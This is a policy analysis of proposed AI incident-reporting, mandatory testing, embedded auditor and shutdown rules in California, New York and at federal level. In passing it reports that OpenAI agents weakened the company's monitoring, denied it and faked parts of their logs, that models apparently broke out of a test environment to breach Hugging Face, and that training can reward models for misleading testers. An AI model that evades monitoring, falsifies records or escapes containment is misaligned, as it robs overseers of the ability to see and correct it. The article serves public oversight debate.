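In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The recommendations, released on November 18, would require outside testing, widen incident reporting and let officials shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

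StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced at the end of October. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. That would bring in well-funded companies that have no product on sale and so may have little revenue.

OpenAI asked California on August 21 to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, and GovAI published seven recommendations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for federal legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

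| Proposal | Status on December 6, 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order N-9-26 | In force, but binds state agencies and not developers | State publishes criteria for outside verification organizations by May 1, 2027 |
| California's November recommendations | Advice to the governor | Legislators can introduce bills from December 7; Becerra takes office in January |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Bill in the New York legislature | Both houses must pass it and the governor must sign it; if it fails this year, its sponsors must reintroduce it |
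| OpenAI's changes to SB 53 | A company's request, not enacted | A California legislator would have to put them in a bill |
| OpenAI's and Amodei's national plans | Requests to Congress | Congress would have to pass a law |
| GovAI's recommendations | Policy advice | A legislature or regulator would have to adopt them |

### Reports before anyone gets hurt

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Newsom's order had the agency consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the kinds that large developers had recently disclosed. The November recommendations would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

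The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face breach wasn't reportable, so a shorter deadline alone would have changed nothing. If the breach had been reportable, the 48-hour deadline would have fallen on July 22, a day after OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI's narrower proposal would require developers to monitor unreleased models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Arnold and Llerena would go much further and base reporting on how much officials would learn from it. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that point to advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. They would also require developers to report the theft of a model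 even if nobody has been hurt.

The table gives the likeliest reading of each proposal, though the details would depend on the wording of an eventual law.

| Event | OpenAI's definition | GovAI's near misses | RAISE Act 2.0's "significant increases in model risk" | Arnold and Llerena's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Visa applications filed by an Anthropic model | Probably not | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
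| Agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and denied it | No, because no third party was involved | Probably | Possibly | Yes |
| Trial showing that a model can help make a bioweapon | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

OpenAI's definition would cover the company's best-known breach but not the cases in which its agents interfered with the company's monitoring. OpenAI wrote the definition two months before it disclosed those cases, so it may not have meant to exclude them. RAISE Act 2.0 would probably require the imaginary developer to report its bioweapons finding within 72 hours, almost three months before New York would learn of it from a quarterly summary.

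Wei and Heim warn that a wide definition could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. If near misses are 300 times as common as harmful events, a company with ten harmful events a year might have to file 3,000 extra reports. A new office such as DIGIT could easily overlook an important one.

Arnold and Llerena propose asking for less information about more events. A developer would send a brief notice about most events and a full account of only the worst. It could report less urgent events in batches, and officials could drop a category once they understood it well. In an emergency, a short notice would be enough until the engineers had fixed the problem. This seems workable, since NASA handles thousands of aviation reports a month and only a few companies develop frontier models. But the agency receiving the reports would need the power to revise the list of reportable events, and enough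 staff to read the reports.

Wider triggers would still miss harm from models that people run on their own computers, where the developer can't observe them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The paper recommends that the law consider a system's autonomy and the tools it can use, as well as how much computing went into its training. It also recommends that businesses that deploy models report incidents.

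### Does a duty to report need a duty to test?

SB 53 already gives large developers a mild incentive to test less, because the summaries they send Cal OES cover only the assessments they have made.

A stricter reporting duty could strengthen the incentive. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to run a $2 million bioweapons trial that it thinks has a 10% chance of revealing a serious danger.

1. With no duty to report, finding the danger early is worth $30 million to the company, because it can fix the model before there is a disaster or a lawsuit. A 10% chance of that is worth $3 million, so the company runs the trial.
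2. A new law then requires the company to report any such finding within 72 hours. The company expects a report to lead to official questions, a delayed launch and legal trouble, at a cost of $15 million. A finding is now worth only $15 million to it, and a 10% chance of one is worth $1.5 million.
3. The trial now costs $500,000 more than it is worth to the company, so the company cancels it.
4. If the model is dangerous, neither the government nor the company knows.

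To change this result, the law would have to make skipping the trial more expensive. In this example, an expected penalty of more than $500,000 would be enough. A bigger fine for failing to report wouldn't change the result, because a company that never ran the trial has no finding to report. The ban on false statements wouldn't help much either, as long as the company didn't claim to have tested the model.

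The company could also run a weaker trial, giving beginners an afternoon with the model instead of a month, or replace the trial with a written quiz. Arnold and Llerena therefore argue that a law requiring companies to report their risk assessments should also set minimum requirements for those assessments. They would also let companies anonymize and combine some reports, so that a company isn't punished for finding a problem. That would work for common problems, but not for the bioweapons finding, because officials would need to know which company had the model.

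They also favor reports on a regular schedule. The testing organization METR has argued that this would give companies less reason to rush their assessments just before a launch.

The incentive to avoid bad news may be weaker in practice than in the example. Companies have other reasons to test, such as keeping customers and staff. OpenAI found in August that its unreleased Astra model had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. It announced the finding and paused some internal work until it had better security controls. But a more secretive company might test less thoroughly if it had to report every bad result to a regulator.

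A duty to report test results should come with a duty to test, to a standard set by someone other than the company. The EU already requires both from providers of models with systemic risk. California would too under the November recommendations. According to the governor's summary, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

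Incident reporting has a similar problem, because a company with poor monitoring discovers fewer escapes and so has less to report. OpenAI has called for compulsory monitoring, which would address this, but The Next Web notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether it will monitor models during training if the law doesn't change. A monitoring duty matters most when there is no outside victim. Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its own systems, but nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed an agent weakening OpenAI's monitoring.

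The usefulness of compulsory testing depends on the quality of the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the evaluations, audits and measures of loss of control in a proposed federal framework relied on methods that don't exist yet and would take years to develop. Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, can reward a model for misleading its testers, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimize this.

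If a legislature wrote today's tests into a statute, companies could have to keep running them for years after they became useless. It would be safer to let an agency update the tests and to require companies to explain what their tests could have missed.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The November recommendations would require independent auditors, licensed by California, to test models. Newsom's order had raised the idea of placing auditors permanently inside large developers' laboratories, and had the agency consider independent checks of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file. RAISE Act 2.0 would create state-licensed "frontier examiners" with a similar job. Amodei's plan would place evaluators inside laboratories and have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

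An evaluator inside the imaginary company could have known about the bioweapons trial in April, but the states might learn of it only from a summary at the end of June. The evaluator's earlier knowledge would help the public only if the law required the evaluator to tell officials about urgent findings.

California has laid some of the legal groundwork. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which covers organizations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

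OpenAI supported four California bills whose subjects included independent safety assessments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements* (2026). Its requests to Congress included evaluations before a model's release and, again, independent assessment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

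Auditors who depend on a company for work may go easy on it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The November recommendations suggest that state officials, rather than the companies, could assign auditors to evaluations. A company then couldn't choose a lenient auditor, and the state could revoke the license of any auditor that lost its independence or expertise.

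Finding enough qualified examiners may be harder. Ben Snyder, of the advocacy group Encode, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as a company's own researchers, or the companies will run "circles around them". The companies are also competing to hire people with that background.

### Investigations and records

Routine audits may not explain why a particular incident happened. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. Such investigations would fill a gap in both American and European law, since the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

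Arnold and Llerena say a proper investigation should find out how hard the test environment was to escape from, whether the prompts put the models under strong pressure to cheat, how the models' safeguards differed from those of public versions, and how long it took to stop the attack. If OpenAI had built a weak test environment, other companies could prevent a repeat with ordinary security work, but they would have much more reason to worry if the models had broken out of a very secure one. Officials can't tell which happened from a short incident report, so Arnold and Llerena want them to have the power to demand more information afterwards.

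Investigators also need to know whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would help victims as well as officials.

GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. This would stop the imaginary company from deleting its trial transcripts the next day. A developer might reasonably want to destroy the transcripts of a bioweapons trial because they would be dangerous if stolen, but it could keep them encrypted and offline until an outside expert had reviewed them. The law should also require logs that agents can't alter, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of theirs.

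Investigators' findings are of little use if companies ignore them. GovAI's proposal would require developers to plan how to fix a failure. It would also have someone check that they fixed it and ensure that the rest of the industry learned from the failure.

### Protection for those who report

GovAI suggests testing safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. California's lawsuit, which relies partly on OpenAI's own admissions, shows why companies might want this.

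A broad safe harbor could let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting its own negligence before anyone else does. An AI safe harbor could cover only accidental violations that the company fixes, as the FAA's does, and could reduce regulators' fines while leaving victims free to sue. These limits would make it less attractive to companies, but it would be hard to justify denying victims compensation to encourage companies to report.

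Kolt and colleagues suggested that developers in a voluntary system post a kind of bond, which they would get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. If a developer had deposited $50 million and could recover $5 million each quarter, staying silent would be expensive even though no law required it to report.

The November recommendations would extend California's whistleblower law to contractors and former employees. This would help the outside virologists who graded the imaginary trial, whom the existing law doesn't cover.

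### Getting reports to people who can act on them

Arnold and Llerena point out that a report has little value if it stays in a state office with limited authority. They criticize state laws that restrict sharing internal-use summaries, because these may contain some of the most important information for national security. They also want American officials to exchange reports with allies. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed a suitable agreement.

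Sharing reports between governments wouldn't have helped Australia with the Medicare breach unless another government had received a report first. It would be much more useful if the reporting duties covered more incidents.

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A leaked report could reveal how to get past a safeguard or expose a company's research to its competitors. SB 53's reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the versions that go to legislators and the governor may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this risk and want clear confidentiality rules. One solution would be to send the technical details only to security agencies and give other officials a summary.

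Some information should still reach the public. Arnold and Llerena found that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, outside experts asked many of the most useful questions about it. They also want governments to warn companies when an AI model discovers a flaw in their software.

Officials also need the power to act against a dangerous model. California's proposed shutdown authority would apply if a company refused to contain a model itself. RAISE Act 2.0 would let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous activities.

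### Conflicting rules and the advantage to big companies

The White House argues that different state laws are costly and inconsistent. If California adopted a 48-hour deadline, a company might have to report the same break-in to California within two days, to New York and Illinois within three, and to the EU within five. But it could satisfy them all by sending similar reports by the earliest deadline.

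Different definitions would cause more trouble. California, New York and Illinois now define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way, but the proposals in California and New York would expand reporting in different ways. A company's lawyers would have to check each event against several definitions before the reporting deadlines.

A single national rule would solve this, and OpenAI says it supports state laws partly as a step toward one. But SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting standard only if it is at least about as strict as California's. If California widened its own rules, a weak federal standard wouldn't qualify.

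Critics also suspect that large companies want expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford them. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a technology executive, as saying that OpenAI may be able to absorb costs that its competitors can't. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

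This objection is stronger against compulsory testing, monitoring and security than against reporting, since a short incident report costs very little. SB 53's revenue threshold and RAISE Act 2.0's spending threshold also exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties. A company just over either threshold would still find an outside evaluation harder to afford than OpenAI would, so the law could require fewer tests of such companies at first.

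Large developers haven't consistently wanted regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for rules had tried less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws.
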